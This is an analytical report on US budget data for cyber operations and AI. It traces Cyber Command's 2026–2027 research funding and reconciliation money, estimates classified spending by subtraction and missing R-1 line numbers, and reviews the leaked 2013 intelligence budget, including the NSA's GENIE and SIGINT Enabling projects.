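| Program element | 2026, yearly act | 2026, reconciliation act | 2026, total | 2027 request |
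|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Operations Technology Support (0306250JCY) | 473.4 | 776.4 | 1,249.8 | 1,303.1 |
| Robust Infrastructure and Access (0208085JCY) | 88.5 | 61.0 | 149.5 | 155.6 |
| Cyber Training Environment (0208086JCY) | 125.0 | 0 | 125.0 | 120.8 |
| Cyber Command and Control (0208097JCY) | 85.8 | 0 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Data and Unified Platform (0208099JCY) | 83.0 | 0 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| CYBERCOM Activities (0208059JCY) | 30.2 | 0 | 30.2 | 31.7 |
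| Total | 886.0 | 837.4 | 1,723.4 | 1,781.9 |

The 2027 request is entirely discretionary and is 101 percent higher than the discretionary money for 2026. But the 2025 reconciliation act added $837.4 million of mandatory money for 2026, and the request is 3.4 percent higher than that year's total. Most of the discretionary increase would replace the mandatory money with funding from the yearly appropriations act.

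The details support this reading. All the mandatory money went to the two program elements with large discretionary increases for 2027. The combined total for the other four barely changed, from $324.1 million to $323.2 million.

The 3.4 percent figure is also uncertain, because the R-1 calls the mandatory column a "spend plan", and the command may commit the money later than planned. If it commits only half of the $837.4 million in 2026 and the rest in 2027, it would have $1.3 billion to commit in 2026 and $2.2 billion in 2027, an increase of 69 percent. Such a delay is plausible, given how slowly the Pentagon as a whole has committed its reconciliation money. The 3.4 percent figure is the right one for describing what the Pentagon planned, but an analyst needs contract data to describe what it actually committed.

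### A $903 million request that became two sums

HigherGov gives the 2026 request for 0306250JCY as $903.0 million. The program ended up with $1.25 billion, 38 percent more than the command had asked for, with $473.4 million from the yearly act and $776.4 million in mandatory money. An analyst who compared the request with only the yearly act would wrongly conclude that Congress had rejected nearly half of it.

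The Pentagon released the request on June 30, 2025. The reconciliation act became law four days later, and the yearly appropriation followed in February 2026. The timing suggests that when Congress passed the appropriation, it knew the program also had money from the reconciliation act and could reduce the yearly funding without shrinking the program.

Another possibility is that the $903.0 million already included money the Pentagon expected from reconciliation. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget* included such money in its request for defense-wide research as a whole, which consisted of $33.9 billion in discretionary funds and $8.9 billion from reconciliation. If the figure for 0306250JCY also combined the two, the cut in the yearly act was smaller than it looks or did not happen.

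GovWin's figures for cyberspace operations were the same with and without reconciliation money, which makes a real cut more likely. The 2026 R-1 lists the two kinds of request in separate columns, so readers can check this in the row for 0306250JCY. The tables that accompany the appropriation act list the request beside the final amount and usually give a short reason for each change.

In either case, 2026 funding is the sum of the two enacted amounts, and the $903.0 million should stay in a separate column for requests.

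### Tracing the $250 million for AI

The money for AI comes from section 20005(a)(25) of the reconciliation act, which provides $250,000,000 for "the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort". AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, has the full wording. The item is in a section about low-cost weapons, between money for an "artificial intelligence ecosystem" and money for quantum computing, so an analyst who searched only the cyber parts of the law could easily miss it.

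The items are worth reading as well as the archive's summary. The summary gives a total of $1,219 million for AI and lists five purposes, but the five matching items in the law add up to $1,019 million.

Congress appropriated the command's reconciliation money for fiscal 2025, the R-1 lists it under 2026, and the Pentagon can commit it until September 30, 2029. None of these dates determines the year in which the command will sign the contracts.

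The R-1 does not show the $250 million separately either. It is most likely part of the $776.4 million in 0306250JCY, because the AI project belongs to that program element. That total is large enough to include all of the AI money, but it does not establish whether any of the money is there.

Other items in the same section of the law give a clue. The $250 million for a digital test environment matches the $250.0 million of mandatory funding in the 2026 column for the "Joint Mission Environment Test Capability". The AI ecosystem and quantum items are also $250 million each, and the same amount appears in the rows for the "Alpha-1" AI program and for a research program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which runs the quantum initiative. The $500 million for advanced wireless technology seems to be split between two rows, $351.4 million and $148.6 million, which add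 up to exactly $500.0 million.

The Pentagon therefore seems to have entered these items in full under 2026, even though the law allows more time. If it treated Cyber Command's item the same way, the whole $250 million is in the 2026 column. This is the best available reading of the plan, but it is inferred from matching amounts, and some of the command's AI money could instead be in operation and maintenance or procurement, which the R-1 does not cover.

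The growth rate depends heavily on the choice of year. The table shows the $250 million added to the requests of $5 million and $138 million under different assumptions.

| When the $250 million counts | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $5 million | $138 million | +2,660% |
| All in 2026 | $255 million | $138 million | −46% |
| Half in 2026, half in 2027 | $130 million | $263 million | +102% |
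| Equal parts from 2026 to 2029 | $67.5 million | $200.5 million | +197% |

Under the Pentagon's apparent plan, the command's identified AI money falls by almost half in 2027. If the command spends more slowly, the money grows, but by far less than 2,660 percent. That figure accurately describes only the change in one project's yearly requests.

Adding up several years avoids most of the problem. The requests and plans for the AI project from 2026 through 2029 total $317 million. The $250 million from the reconciliation act must also be committed by the end of fiscal 2029, so the combined total is $567 million however the command spreads it, an average of about $142 million a year. An analyst who missed the act would leave out 44 percent of the total.

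The $567 million mixes money that Congress has granted with requests and plans it may change. Adding it up this way also assumes that the law's "lines of effort" and the budget project do not pay for the same thing twice. The law's phrase is broader, so some of the $250 million may go to AI work outside CY50H1, such as the threat detection tests in "Data and Analytics". That doesn't affect a total of the command's AI money, but it does affect a history of the AI project alone, so the two should have separate rows.

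The R-1 also shows how much the program element's other projects would have to change. With mandatory money included, 0306250JCY grows by only $53.2 million in 2027. If its AI project grows from $5 million to $138 million, the other projects together must lose about $80 million. If the AI project instead had $255 million in 2026, the others must gain about $170 million. An analyst can look for evidence of either change in the 2027 R-2 exhibit, which lists the projects side by side, after checking whether its 2026 column includes the mandatory money.

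### The item for offensive operations in the Pacific

The reconciliation act also funds offensive cyber operations, under a heading about improving the capabilities of Indo-Pacific Command, the US military command for the region that includes China. Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025) gave the amount as $1 million, but TechRadar's *Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" set to award $1 billion funding* gave it as $1 billion over four years.

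The larger figure is correct. Section 20009 of Public Law 119-21 provides $1,000,000,000 for "offensive cyber operations". Readers can check the amount in the law's official text or in the Senate amendment to the bill, which the Congressional Record's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* reproduces.

The R-1 provides an independent check on the size. It lists $837.4 million of mandatory research money for Cyber Command in 2026. The AI item can account for at most $250 million of that, so at least $587.4 million must have come from other parts of the act. A $1 billion item could have supplied all of this remainder, far more than a $1 million item could. The R-1 does not show the source, so this is an inference. If the item was the source, that would also explain why most of the mandatory money is in the program element that pays for cyber weapons.

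If so, the heading in the law doesn't reliably show who spends the money. Congress gave it to the Secretary of Defense for a purpose connected with the Pacific, but much of it seems to have gone to Cyber Command, which is based in Maryland. Up to $412.6 million would remain for other accounts, other agencies or secret programs. TechRadar's "over the next four years" is also easy to misread as $250 million a year, but the law sets only a deadline for committing the money, not yearly amounts.

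The item's purpose is clearer than that of almost any other cyber line in the US budget, but its description contains no reference to AI, so under the coding rule it adds nothing to the total for AI cyber operations. It belongs in a separate list of offensive cyber funding whose AI share is unknown. If the share were 10 percent, it would come to $100 million. An analyst applying such a share would first need to subtract any part of the $1 billion already counted in 0306250JCY.

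## Estimating what sits inside classified accounts

Secret programs have no public justification book, so an analyst cannot examine them individually, but can calculate the residual, which is their combined funding, by subtracting every visible line from the published total.

The Army's applied research budget is small enough to work out by hand. In the 2027 R-1, the Department of War gives a total of $914.034 million. The eighteen public lines with a request for that year add up to $881.151 million. The remaining $32.883 million is exactly the amount in the Army's "Classified Programs" row for applied research.

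For research money, then, the Pentagon prints the answer. Most other totals have no such row, and their residual also includes public spending that the analyst has missed:

total = visible lines + public money not yet found + secret money

The residual is an upper limit on the secret money only if every line the analyst subtracts is part of the total. Subtracting a line that isn't makes the residual too small, so the secret money may exceed it.

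### Who holds the secret research money

The table divides the R-1's Classified Programs rows by account, in billions of dollars.

| Account | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Share of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 18.3 | 19.4 | 29.1 | 49.6% |
| Space Force | 5.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 29.5% |
| Defense-wide | 8.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 15.3% |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.7% |
| Army | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9% |
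| Total | 35.3 | 37.2 | 58.7 | 100% |

The total rises by $21.5 billion in 2027, or 58 percent, and the Air Force and Space Force account for 95 percent of the increase. But this compares the 2027 request with money that Congress has already granted for 2026. The Department of War asked for $43.9 billion for 2026 in the previous year's R-1, $6.8 billion more than it now lists for that year. The 2027 request is 34 percent larger than the 2026 request.

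The 2027 figure may shrink too. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a defense total within $26 million of the request, but it added $92.0 billion for munitions, drones and other priorities. Other lines must lose money to pay for that, and any cuts to secret programs are in the classified annex.

Little of the $58.7 billion is clearly for cyber operations. The Space Force's public research is mostly for satellites, launches and tracking objects in orbit, so its secret research probably is too. Some of it could be cyber work, since the service's public lines include $481.3 million for "DCO-Space", apparently for defending space systems against hackers. The Air Force's secret money could be for aircraft, missiles or satellites, and much of it may belong to other agencies.

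The defense-wide row is more likely to contain cyber research. The R-1 lists all $9.0 billion of it under a single "Classified Organization". Cyber Command, DARPA and other defense agencies have their own entries, but the NSA does not, so any NSA research in the defense-wide account is probably in this row, along with research by other intelligence agencies.

Assuming that a certain percentage of classified spending goes to AI cyber operations would give an unreliable estimate. One percent of $58.7 billion is $587 million, more than four times the 2027 request for Cyber Command's AI project. Raising the assumed share from 1 to 2 percent would add more to the estimate than all the AI cyber spending the command has labeled.

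The Classified Programs rows also leave out some secret research. Eight Navy lines have only a code name as a title, such as CHALK CORAL, RETRACT MAPLE and PILOT FISH. They have ordinary line numbers and amounts, so they are not in the Navy's Classified Programs row, but outsiders can't tell what the money buys. The 2027 requests for these eight lines total $4.6 billion, compared with $2.8 billion for the Classified Programs row.

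Accounts other than research also contain secret money. In its primer on classified defense funding, the Congressional Research Service added up the "classified programs" lines for operation and maintenance, procurement and research in the 2025 request. They came to $89.9 billion, or 10.6 percent of the Pentagon's discretionary request. The primer warns that budget documents may not identify every secret program as classified, so the total may be too low.

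### Missing line numbers

Each public line in the R-1 is numbered in the left margin, and some numbers are missing. In the Army's applied research list, for example, line 27 is followed by line 29. The secret row at the end of each list always has the dummy number 999, so it doesn't account for the missing numbers. Officials probably number a complete list and then remove the secret lines from the public copy.

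A full count of the 2027 list finds 66 missing numbers.

| Account | Missing numbers | Secret research request | Average per missing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-wide | 30 | $9.0 billion | $299 million |
| Air Force | 17 | $29.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Army | 11 | $511.5 million | $46.5 million |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 4 | $2.8 billion | $689 million |
| Space Force | 4 | $17.3 billion | $4.3 billion |

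The average amount per gap varies so much between services that you can't estimate the money from the number of gaps. The Army has eleven gaps and the Space Force has four, but the Space Force has 34 times as much secret research money.

The gaps do match the secret rows by stage of research. The R-1 divides each account into stages, and ten of the 39 stages have a Classified Programs row. All ten have at least one missing line number, and none of the other 29 has a gap inside it. Three gaps fall exactly between two stages, and in each case at least one of the two has a secret row. The ten stages have just under half of all the line numbers, so chance is very unlikely to have put every gap in or beside them.

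The contrast is clearest in the defense-wide list. Its prototype and system development stages together have 87 line numbers, with no gaps and no secret row. Operational system development, the stage for systems in use or close to it, has 29 gaps and a secret row of $8.9 billion. The one remaining gap is in management support, which has a secret row of $37.0 million.

The evidence suggests that canceled programs don't leave gaps in the numbering. The R-1 keeps listing a canceled line as long as the line has money in any year the document covers, as with the Army's three AI lines. The 2026 list also included three Army lines that had money only for 2024. The Department of War dropped them from the 2027 list and renumbered the surrounding lines without leaving a gap.

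The gaps persist from year to year. In the first four stages of the Army's 2026 list, the missing line numbers are 29, 57, 59, 96 and 98. In 2027 they are 28, 55, 57, 95 and 97. The numbers changed because other lines were added or removed, but each gap is still between the same two program elements. A continuing secret program would produce this pattern. Some gaps could instead be numbers that officials reserved and never used, or old secret lines with no money in 2027. A single hidden line could also fund several projects, so the 66 gaps do not necessarily represent 66 secret programs.

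The three Army lines that disappeared may explain some of the Army's secret money. They had vague titles, such as "Army Applied Research", and totaled $384.0 million in 2024. In applied research, the public line ends at $38.1 million in 2024 and a secret row begins at $35.8 million in 2025. In advanced technology, a public line ends at $141.0 million and a secret row begins at $155.5 million. The similar amounts suggest that the Army moved existing work into the secret rows. Its secret research rose from $28.0 million to $584.1 million in 2025, and an analyst who missed the vanished lines would think that nearly all of the increase was new activity.

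### What a gap shows about the hidden line

Within each stage, the public lines are listed in order of their program element numbers, except that numbers beginning with 06 come first. If the hidden lines follow the same order, a gap gives a range for the hidden number. In that case, at least 25 of the 29 hidden operational lines in the defense-wide list must have numbers beginning with 03, the category for intelligence and communications.

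The range of possible program numbers is sometimes narrow. Line 251 is missing between 0303140D8Z and 0303140K, so the hidden line must also be 0303140, with a different suffix. That number belongs to the "Information Systems Security Program", which several organizations run under their own suffixes. The suffixes that fit between D and K include G, which the Pentagon has used for the NSA, as well as E for DARPA and J for the Joint Staff. An NSA program to protect information systems is a good guess, and this is the only gap in the defense-wide list with a strong clue to its subject.

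For most missing budget lines, the range of possible program element numbers is too wide to show whether the line funds a secret cyber program. Nine consecutive lines are missing just before Cyber Command's main program element, 0306250JCY, but their numbers could fall anywhere from 0305601K up to 0306250JCY. The Air Force's public programs in that range include mobile command centers and software for rescuing personnel. Three more lines are missing just after the Air Force's two main cyber operations lines, and the range of possible numbers for those three includes a public program that buys small attack drones.

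If a stage has one gap and one secret row, the row probably gives the cost of a single hidden line. In the defense-wide management support stage, for example, line 220 is missing. Its program element number falls between 0305172K and 0305208K, and its 2027 request would be $37.0 million. The same reasoning gives $32.9 million for line 28 of the Army's list and $89.1 million for line 171. These are the most precise figures that subtraction can produce for secret research.

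### Secret money in the Air Force budget

Secret money may be "pass-through", which Congress appropriates to one organization for another to use. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) defines pass-through for the Air Force as money in the department's budget that the department does not manage, execute or use for its own missions. The definition includes money for the national and military intelligence programs.

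The Air Force publishes one total for this money, which it calls "non-blue". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts it at $52.3 billion for 2027, or 13.4 percent of the department's request. The magazine belongs to an association that has lobbied Congress for a clearer separation, but the figures come from the department's own budget presentation. The table compares these figures with the Air Force's classified funding across all accounts, not just research.

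| Year | Air Force secret money | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $45.0 billion | $45.2 billion |
| 2026 | $48.0 billion | $48.3 billion |
| 2027 request | $57.0 billion | $52.3 billion |

In 2025 and 2026, the Air Force's classified money nearly equaled its pass-through money, which is for other agencies. Almost all of the classified money may have been for those agencies. Alternatively, the Air Force may have had large classified programs of its own while some of the pass-through money was in public lines, and the totals nearly matched by coincidence. Subtracting the pass-through money from the classified money gives a firmer result for 2027. At least $4.7 billion of the classified money must be for the Air Force itself, even if all the pass-through money is classified and in the Air Force's accounts.

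The magazine also reports that the secret budgets of the Air Force and Space Force would together grow by "nearly $9 billion", but its own table lists that increase for the Air Force alone and a combined increase of $19.8 billion.

Outsiders don't know what most of the pass-through money buys. An earlier report in Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a 2013 RAND study that listed the Defense Health Program, special operations and the National Intelligence Program as recipients. According to the magazine, many people believe that most of the money pays for satellites, a view that gained support when the Air Force secretary suggested moving the funding to the Space Force. If they are right, less of the Air Force's secret research funding is available for cyber operations than the $29.1 billion row suggests. But the NSA and the CIA could also receive some of the money, and each agency's share is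 secret.

Repeated attempts to end the arrangement have failed. In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed moving the pass-through money into the defense-wide accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House said the idea needed more study, and Congress left it out of the final law. At a Senate hearing in 2021, when the sum was about $39 billion, a senator complained about the arrangement and the acting Air Force secretary replied that there were "classified reasons why that exists", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Reviewing Deceptive Air Force 'Pass-through' Budget Account*.

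### Earlier estimates of the secret share

Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst, made one of the better-known estimates of secret weapons spending while at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom*, the group found $35.8 billion for secret programs in the Pentagon's 2010 request for developing and buying equipment, more than double the 1995 low after inflation. The Air Force had about $29 billion of it, or 81 percent. In the 2027 research request, the Air Force and Space Force together have 79 percent of the secret funding, so the concentration has barely changed in 17 years.

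Harrison's figure and the Congressional Research Service's $89.9 billion are not directly comparable, because only the later figure includes operation and maintenance. Putting them in one series would show secret spending rising two and a half times in 15 years, but part of the increase would come from the second count covering more accounts. Harrison also looked at who spends the money, and said in a later interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine that he knew of no other service with pass-through money close to the Air Force's scale.

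Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (2018), objected that secret spending also distorts the public figures. He called the black budget "actually deceptive and misleading" because the published Air Force budget includes money that the Air Force never controls. This affects estimates made by subtraction, which rely on published totals. An analyst can add up the Air Force's secret rows correctly and still be wrong to call the sum Air Force spending.

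### The published intelligence totals

The National Intelligence Program and the Military Intelligence Program are the other large totals an analyst might try to subtract from. The table lists recent figures.

| Program | Appropriated | 2026 request | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | $73.3 billion (2025) | $81.9 billion | $81.9 billion |
| Military | $30.9 billion (2026) | $33.6 billion | $50.0 billion |

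The two requests for 2027 add up to $131.9 billion, 30 percent more than the $101.6 billion requested for 2025. ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had until October 30, 2026, to publish the 2026 appropriation for the national program. An analyst updating this table should look for that figure first.

The government took decades to start publishing these totals regularly. The Church Committee, which the Senate set up in 1975 to study intelligence activities, recommended publishing the overall figure. A commission in the 1990s noted that CIA money was in the defense budget "for secrecy reasons". The government released overall totals for 1997 and 1998, but yearly publication began only with the 2007 disclosure law. The first figure under that law was $43.5 billion for the national program in 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The first military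 total released was $27 billion for 2010, and the government later released the military figures for 2007 through 2009.

The first military request became public in February 2012, a year after the first national one, according to ODNI.

Subtraction reveals very little here because there are almost no visible lines to subtract. When ODNI releases the national total, it exempts only unclassified appropriations from secrecy. On the military side, the research lines with "MIP" in their titles total less than $50 million for 2027, which is under 0.1 percent of the $50.0 billion request. Other public lines surely belong to the military program, but their titles don't identify them, and an analyst who guessed might subtract lines that were never in the total.

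### Subtracting from the cyberspace total

The Pentagon's request of $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities in 2027 is a better starting point, because it is limited to cyber work and includes secret programs. One of its three parts, "research and development", is $633 million, but Cyber Command's public research lines in the R-1 total $1.8 billion. Subtracting the public lines from the $633 million leaves a residual of about minus $1.1 billion, which is impossible. A negative residual is a sign that two documents divide the money differently. In this case, the Pentagon must count most of the command's research under another part of the total, probably cyberspace operations.

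Subtracting from the whole $20.5 billion is safer. If that total includes all of Cyber Command's public research lines, subtracting them leaves $18.7 billion. An analyst shouldn't subtract the command's full $4.1 billion for operations, because part of it may be secret.

The Pentagon counts $18.7 billion as cyberspace activity. Even if all of that were secret research, at least $40.0 billion of the $58.7 billion in the secret research rows, or 68 percent, must be for other work. The $18.7 billion is not an estimate of secret cyber spending, since it includes encryption equipment, salaries, network maintenance and other public costs.

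Excluding the $12.1 billion for cybersecurity, which mostly protects the Pentagon's own systems, lowers the limit to about $6.5 billion, or 11 percent of classified research funding. This lower limit is less reliable because the cybersecurity money may include some classified defensive work. Neither limit necessarily covers all espionage spending, because the cyber total may omit some of the espionage spending in the intelligence programs.

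The totals overlap by unknown amounts, so combining them cannot produce a more exact figure. For example, subtracting the intelligence totals from the secret rows would subtract money for projects that were never in those rows.

Multiplying a limit by an assumed AI share doesn't produce a new limit either. Ten percent of $6.5 billion is $650 million, but secret AI cyber spending could exceed that if AI's real share were above 10 percent. The only strict upper limit on the AI part is the whole $6.5 billion, which has the same weakness about defensive work.

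### An amount without a purpose

More careful arithmetic can narrow the estimate of secret money, but it cannot show what the money is for. Line 220 in the defense-wide list has a narrow range of possible numbers and a probable request of $37.0 million, which is about as well defined as a hidden line can be. Public programs with numbers in the same range include reconnaissance aircraft and systems for sharing intelligence. The residual would be $37.0 million whether the line funds an AI tool for breaking into foreign networks or a new camera for an aircraft.

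Changes in classified spending over time don't show what the money is for either. Classified defense-wide research funding rises by $1.0 billion in 2027, the same year that Cyber Command asks for much more AI money. The increase could be a similar investment by the NSA, but it could also pay for satellite ground stations, or for existing programs that officials moved out of the public list, as the Army seems to have done in 2025. An analyst should record the amount, the account and the stage of research, and enter the purpose as unknown.

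## What the leaked 2013 intelligence budget shows

The black budget that Edward Snowden leaked shows what some secret US cyber programs cost in fiscal 2013 and what the money was for. It also shows how a secret account is divided, and readers can use it to check estimates that outsiders made before the leak. It has no category for AI and is too old to show what AI costs now.

### What became public

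*Revealed* (Gellman and Miller, 2013) is based on a 178-page summary of the National Intelligence Program, dated February 2012. The *Post* published only summary tables and charts. An online archive lists ODNI's *FY2013 Congressional Budget Justification* (2012) at 43 pages, about a quarter of the summary. The Federation of American Scientists counted 90 percent as withheld, a higher share than these page counts imply, but it may have been referring to a longer set of volumes or a smaller first release.

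The summary has little detail on individual projects. That detail comes from a 570-page volume on the Consolidated Cryptologic Program, which includes the NSA. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) quotes from the volume, and news organizations and archives have posted some of its pages.

The government's own disclosures for the same period were much less detailed. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, had released a redacted copy of its volume, NRO's *FY 2013 Congressional Budget Justification* (2012), in December 2012. Two months before the leak, ODNI's *DNI Releases Updated Budget Figure for FY 2014 Appropriations* (2013) gave only a single total of $52.2 billion for the following year. ODNI's April figure for the same request, $48.2 billion, had left out war funding.

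| 2013 request | Kind of figure | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | Total | $52.6 billion | 100% |
| CIA | Agency | $14.7 billion | 28% |
| NSA | Agency | $10.8 billion | 21% |
| Countering unconventional weapons | Mission | $6.7 billion | 13% |
| Cyber operations | Mission | $4.3 billion | 8% |

### One budget sorted two ways

The agency and mission figures in this table come from two separate breakdowns of the same $52.6 billion. The five missions are fighting terrorism, stopping the spread of unconventional weapons, warning US leaders about events abroad, defending against foreign spies and conducting cyber operations. Adding the NSA's $10.8 billion to the $4.3 billion for cyber operations would count the NSA's cyber work twice.

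The Intercept's *Medical Intelligence in Black Budget FY 2013 Volume 1* (2016) includes a few pages on unconventional weapons that show how the agencies made the second division. A table lists projects from several agencies with the percentage of each project's funding assigned to the mission, for a total of $6,685.1 million. One of the projects is the Defense Intelligence Agency's work on medical intelligence, so part of that project's budget is counted in both the weapons total and the agency's own total.

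The budget requested $651.7 million for GENIE, the NSA's main project for breaking into foreign networks. The percentages make it risky to subtract that from the $4.3 billion to find what other cyber operations cost. GENIE also collected the communications of suspected terrorists, so the agencies may have assigned some of its money to counterterrorism. Subtracting the full request would then remove money that was never in the cyber total.

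### Reading the GENIE exhibit

NSA's *Computer Network Operations GENIE* is a nine-page exhibit much like an R-2A, but it covers every account that funds the project, not only research. The table lists funding in millions of dollars.

| | 2011 actual | 2012 enacted | 2013 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | 342.5 | 312.3 | 343.9 |
| Research | 272.6 | 323.9 | 302.2 |
| Procurement | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
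| Total | 615.2 | 636.2 | 651.7 |
| Civilian posts | 1,110 | 1,238 | 1,231 |
| Military posts | 456 | 572 | 639 |

An analyst who saw only GENIE's research budget would have missed more than half of the project's funding and thought the project was shrinking. In the 2013 request, research funding fell by 7 percent while the project's total funding grew by 2 percent. The NSA had moved the project's remaining 191 research posts into operation and maintenance. Pay for those posts was $26.0 million in 2012, more than the drop in research funding.

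The $651.7 million total excludes some of GENIE's costs. The exhibit lists 639 military posts but no pay for them, and the costs it does list already add up to the full total. GENIE's civilians cost about $141,000 each in pay and benefits. At that rate, the military staff would add about $90 million, or 14 percent. The exhibit also covers only the national program's share of the work and refers readers to another volume for related spending in the Military Intelligence Program.

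Contract services made up 63 percent of the 2013 request ($411.2 million), compared with $173.1 million for civilian pay. By activity, about half of the request ($328.6 million) was for "Deployable Tools", the software and hardware used in intrusions, and a quarter ($161.5 million) was for running the operations.

The NSA asked for $25.1 million for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" and for making its tools last longer on target systems. The exhibit lists this sum among the changes from 2012, so it is an increase, not a total. The exhibit does not show how much the NSA was already spending on software flaws.

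GENIE was mainly for espionage, but it also served attack and defense. The NSA let Cyber Command use GENIE's capabilities for military operations under the command's own legal authority, and used GENIE to detect foreign operations against the Pentagon's networks. The exhibit doesn't divide the money among these uses, so even an analyst with the full secret text would have to enter "mixed, no split", as with Cyber Command's AI project in the 2027 request.

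### Why cost per operation is meaningless

Gellman and Nakashima also reported from the leaked budget that US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. GENIE spent $615.2 million that year, but the two figures describe different activities, so dividing one by the other (about $2.7 million) does not give the cost per operation.

The 231 operations are a total for all the intelligence services, while GENIE is a single NSA project. According to Gellman and Nakashima, the CIA's Information Operations Center carried out some of the most notable offensive operations, and the CIA paid for the center from its own budget.

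The count of 231 probably excludes most of GENIE's work. The reporters cite a presidential directive that defines offensive operations as those meant to "manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy" information or computers. Most GENIE operations instead got into a system and stayed there to collect information, which US doctrine calls exploitation. The directive dates from October 2012, eight months after the budget, so the agencies may have counted using a somewhat different definition.

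GENIE's cost per unit of output depends heavily on what is counted. In 2011, GENIE had implants, which are hidden software or hardware that keeps access open, on 68,975 machines and made full use of 8,448 of them.

| 2011 GENIE spending divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 231 offensive operations | $2.7 million |
| 8,448 machines in full use | $73,000 |
| 68,975 machines with implants | $8,900 |

The highest result is about 300 times the lowest. Even the two prices per machine are doubtful, because the 2011 money also paid for tools and infrastructure that the NSA would use for years, and earlier budgets probably paid for many of the implants.

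The same care with dates applies to staffing figures. The article cites "a staff of 1,870 people" alongside the 2011 machines, but that is the number of civilian and military posts in the 2013 request. The exhibit lists 1,566 posts for 2011. Using the 2013 figure makes GENIE's staff look 19 percent larger than it was in 2011.

### SIGINT Enabling, a secret line with a bland title

The same volume has an exhibit for a project called SIGINT Enabling. SIGINT is short for signals intelligence, the collection of communications and other electronic signals. A reader couldn't tell from the project's title what the money bought. According to the NSA's *Computer Network Operations SIGINT Enabling*, the agency worked with US and foreign technology companies, sometimes covertly, to make commercial products easier for it to exploit.

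The project's budget fell from $298.6 million in 2011 to $275.4 million in 2012, and the request for 2013 was $254.9 million. The request was a net reduction of $20.4 million. The NSA cut $20.8 million from contractors to pay for other priorities and $10.0 million to reduce the deficit, but added $10.4 million, mostly for work on wireless networks and for more support to intrusions. Budget pressure explains much of the fall, but an analyst who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the NSA was losing interest in this kind of work.

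Staff numbers would have been a poor guide to the size of SIGINT Enabling's budget. The project had 141 civilian posts and no military ones in the 2013 request. That works out to $1.8 million per post, compared with about $350,000 for GENIE, because 84 percent of SIGINT Enabling's money went to contract services. Applying GENIE's ratio to the 141 posts would have produced an estimate of $49 million, less than a fifth of the actual request.

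The two exhibits can also be used to check the press coverage. Gellman and Nakashima reported that the cryptologic budget included $1.02 billion for cyber operations, with roughly one-third going to the defense of military and other classified networks. GENIE and SIGINT Enabling, both listed under "Computer Network Operations", add up to $906.6 million. If both are part of the $1.02 billion, only about $113 million, or 11 percent, is left for defense. The reporters may have subtracted only GENIE and treated the rest as defense. That would give 36 percent, but it would count SIGINT Enabling, a project for weakening commercial products, as defense.

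"Cyber operations" can therefore refer to at least three sums in the same leaked budget: $4.3 billion for the mission across all agencies, $1.02 billion in the cryptologic program, or $651.7 million for GENIE. An analyst should record which sum a source uses before comparing it with other figures.

### Machine learning and automation

One project in the leaked budget included machine learning research, though it wasn't for hacking. *Black Budget* (The Intercept, 2015) lists a 2013 request of $29.4 million and eight civilian posts for the NSA's Human Language Technology Research project. The project paid for software that turned speech into text, translated it and found names in it, so that analysts could search intercepted communications. It included research into "human language exploitation and machine learning" with companies and universities, but the budget exhibit doesn't list a separate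 amount for that research.

Under the coding rule, the coder leaves this project out because its text doesn't describe AI performing or assisting an intrusion or a defense. The text does contain a definite AI term and refers to the NSA's "cyber missions", so a search for the two terms would include the full $29.4 million. But that reference is in a general sentence about cooperation between technical staff.

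The GENIE exhibit has the opposite problem. Its plan for "automated and on-demand" operations to reduce manual work is clearly a cyber task, but the exhibit has no definite AI term and gives no cost for the plan. In 2011, GENIE was making full use of only 12 percent of the machines it had access to, which shows why the NSA wanted automation. According to Gellman and Nakashima, the NSA had too few human operators and had brought in an automated system, code-named TURBINE, that could manage "potentially millions of implants". They found TURBINE in a separate reference document, which gave no cost for it. TURBINE could have run on simple rules, and their account doesn't describe it as learning from data.

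A page of performance targets in another part of The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) shows another way to overcount. The NSA aimed to make 350,000 voice files searchable by text in 2011 and managed about 285,000. The $423.8 million listed beside this target is the budget of an entire project called Analytics Modernization, not just the speech software. The same $423.8 million appears beside a target for data storage and is probably also part of the $595.3 million listed beside a target for the cost of analysis, so adding up the page would count it twice, and probably three times.

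The coding rule gives a total of zero for AI cyber operations across the GENIE, SIGINT Enabling and language exhibits. GENIE's high amount would have been $651.7 million instead of zero if officials had described the planned automation as machine learning. The zero reflects how officials described the work in February 2012 and does not rule out that some of the tools used statistical learning.

### How good the earlier estimates were

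Before the leak, a news estimate put the NSA's budget at about $10 billion, 7 percent below the $10.8 billion in the documents. Estimates for the CIA were much further below the actual figure. Gellman and Miller wrote that the CIA's $14.7 billion request "vastly exceeds outside estimates" and was nearly 50 percent above the NSA's.

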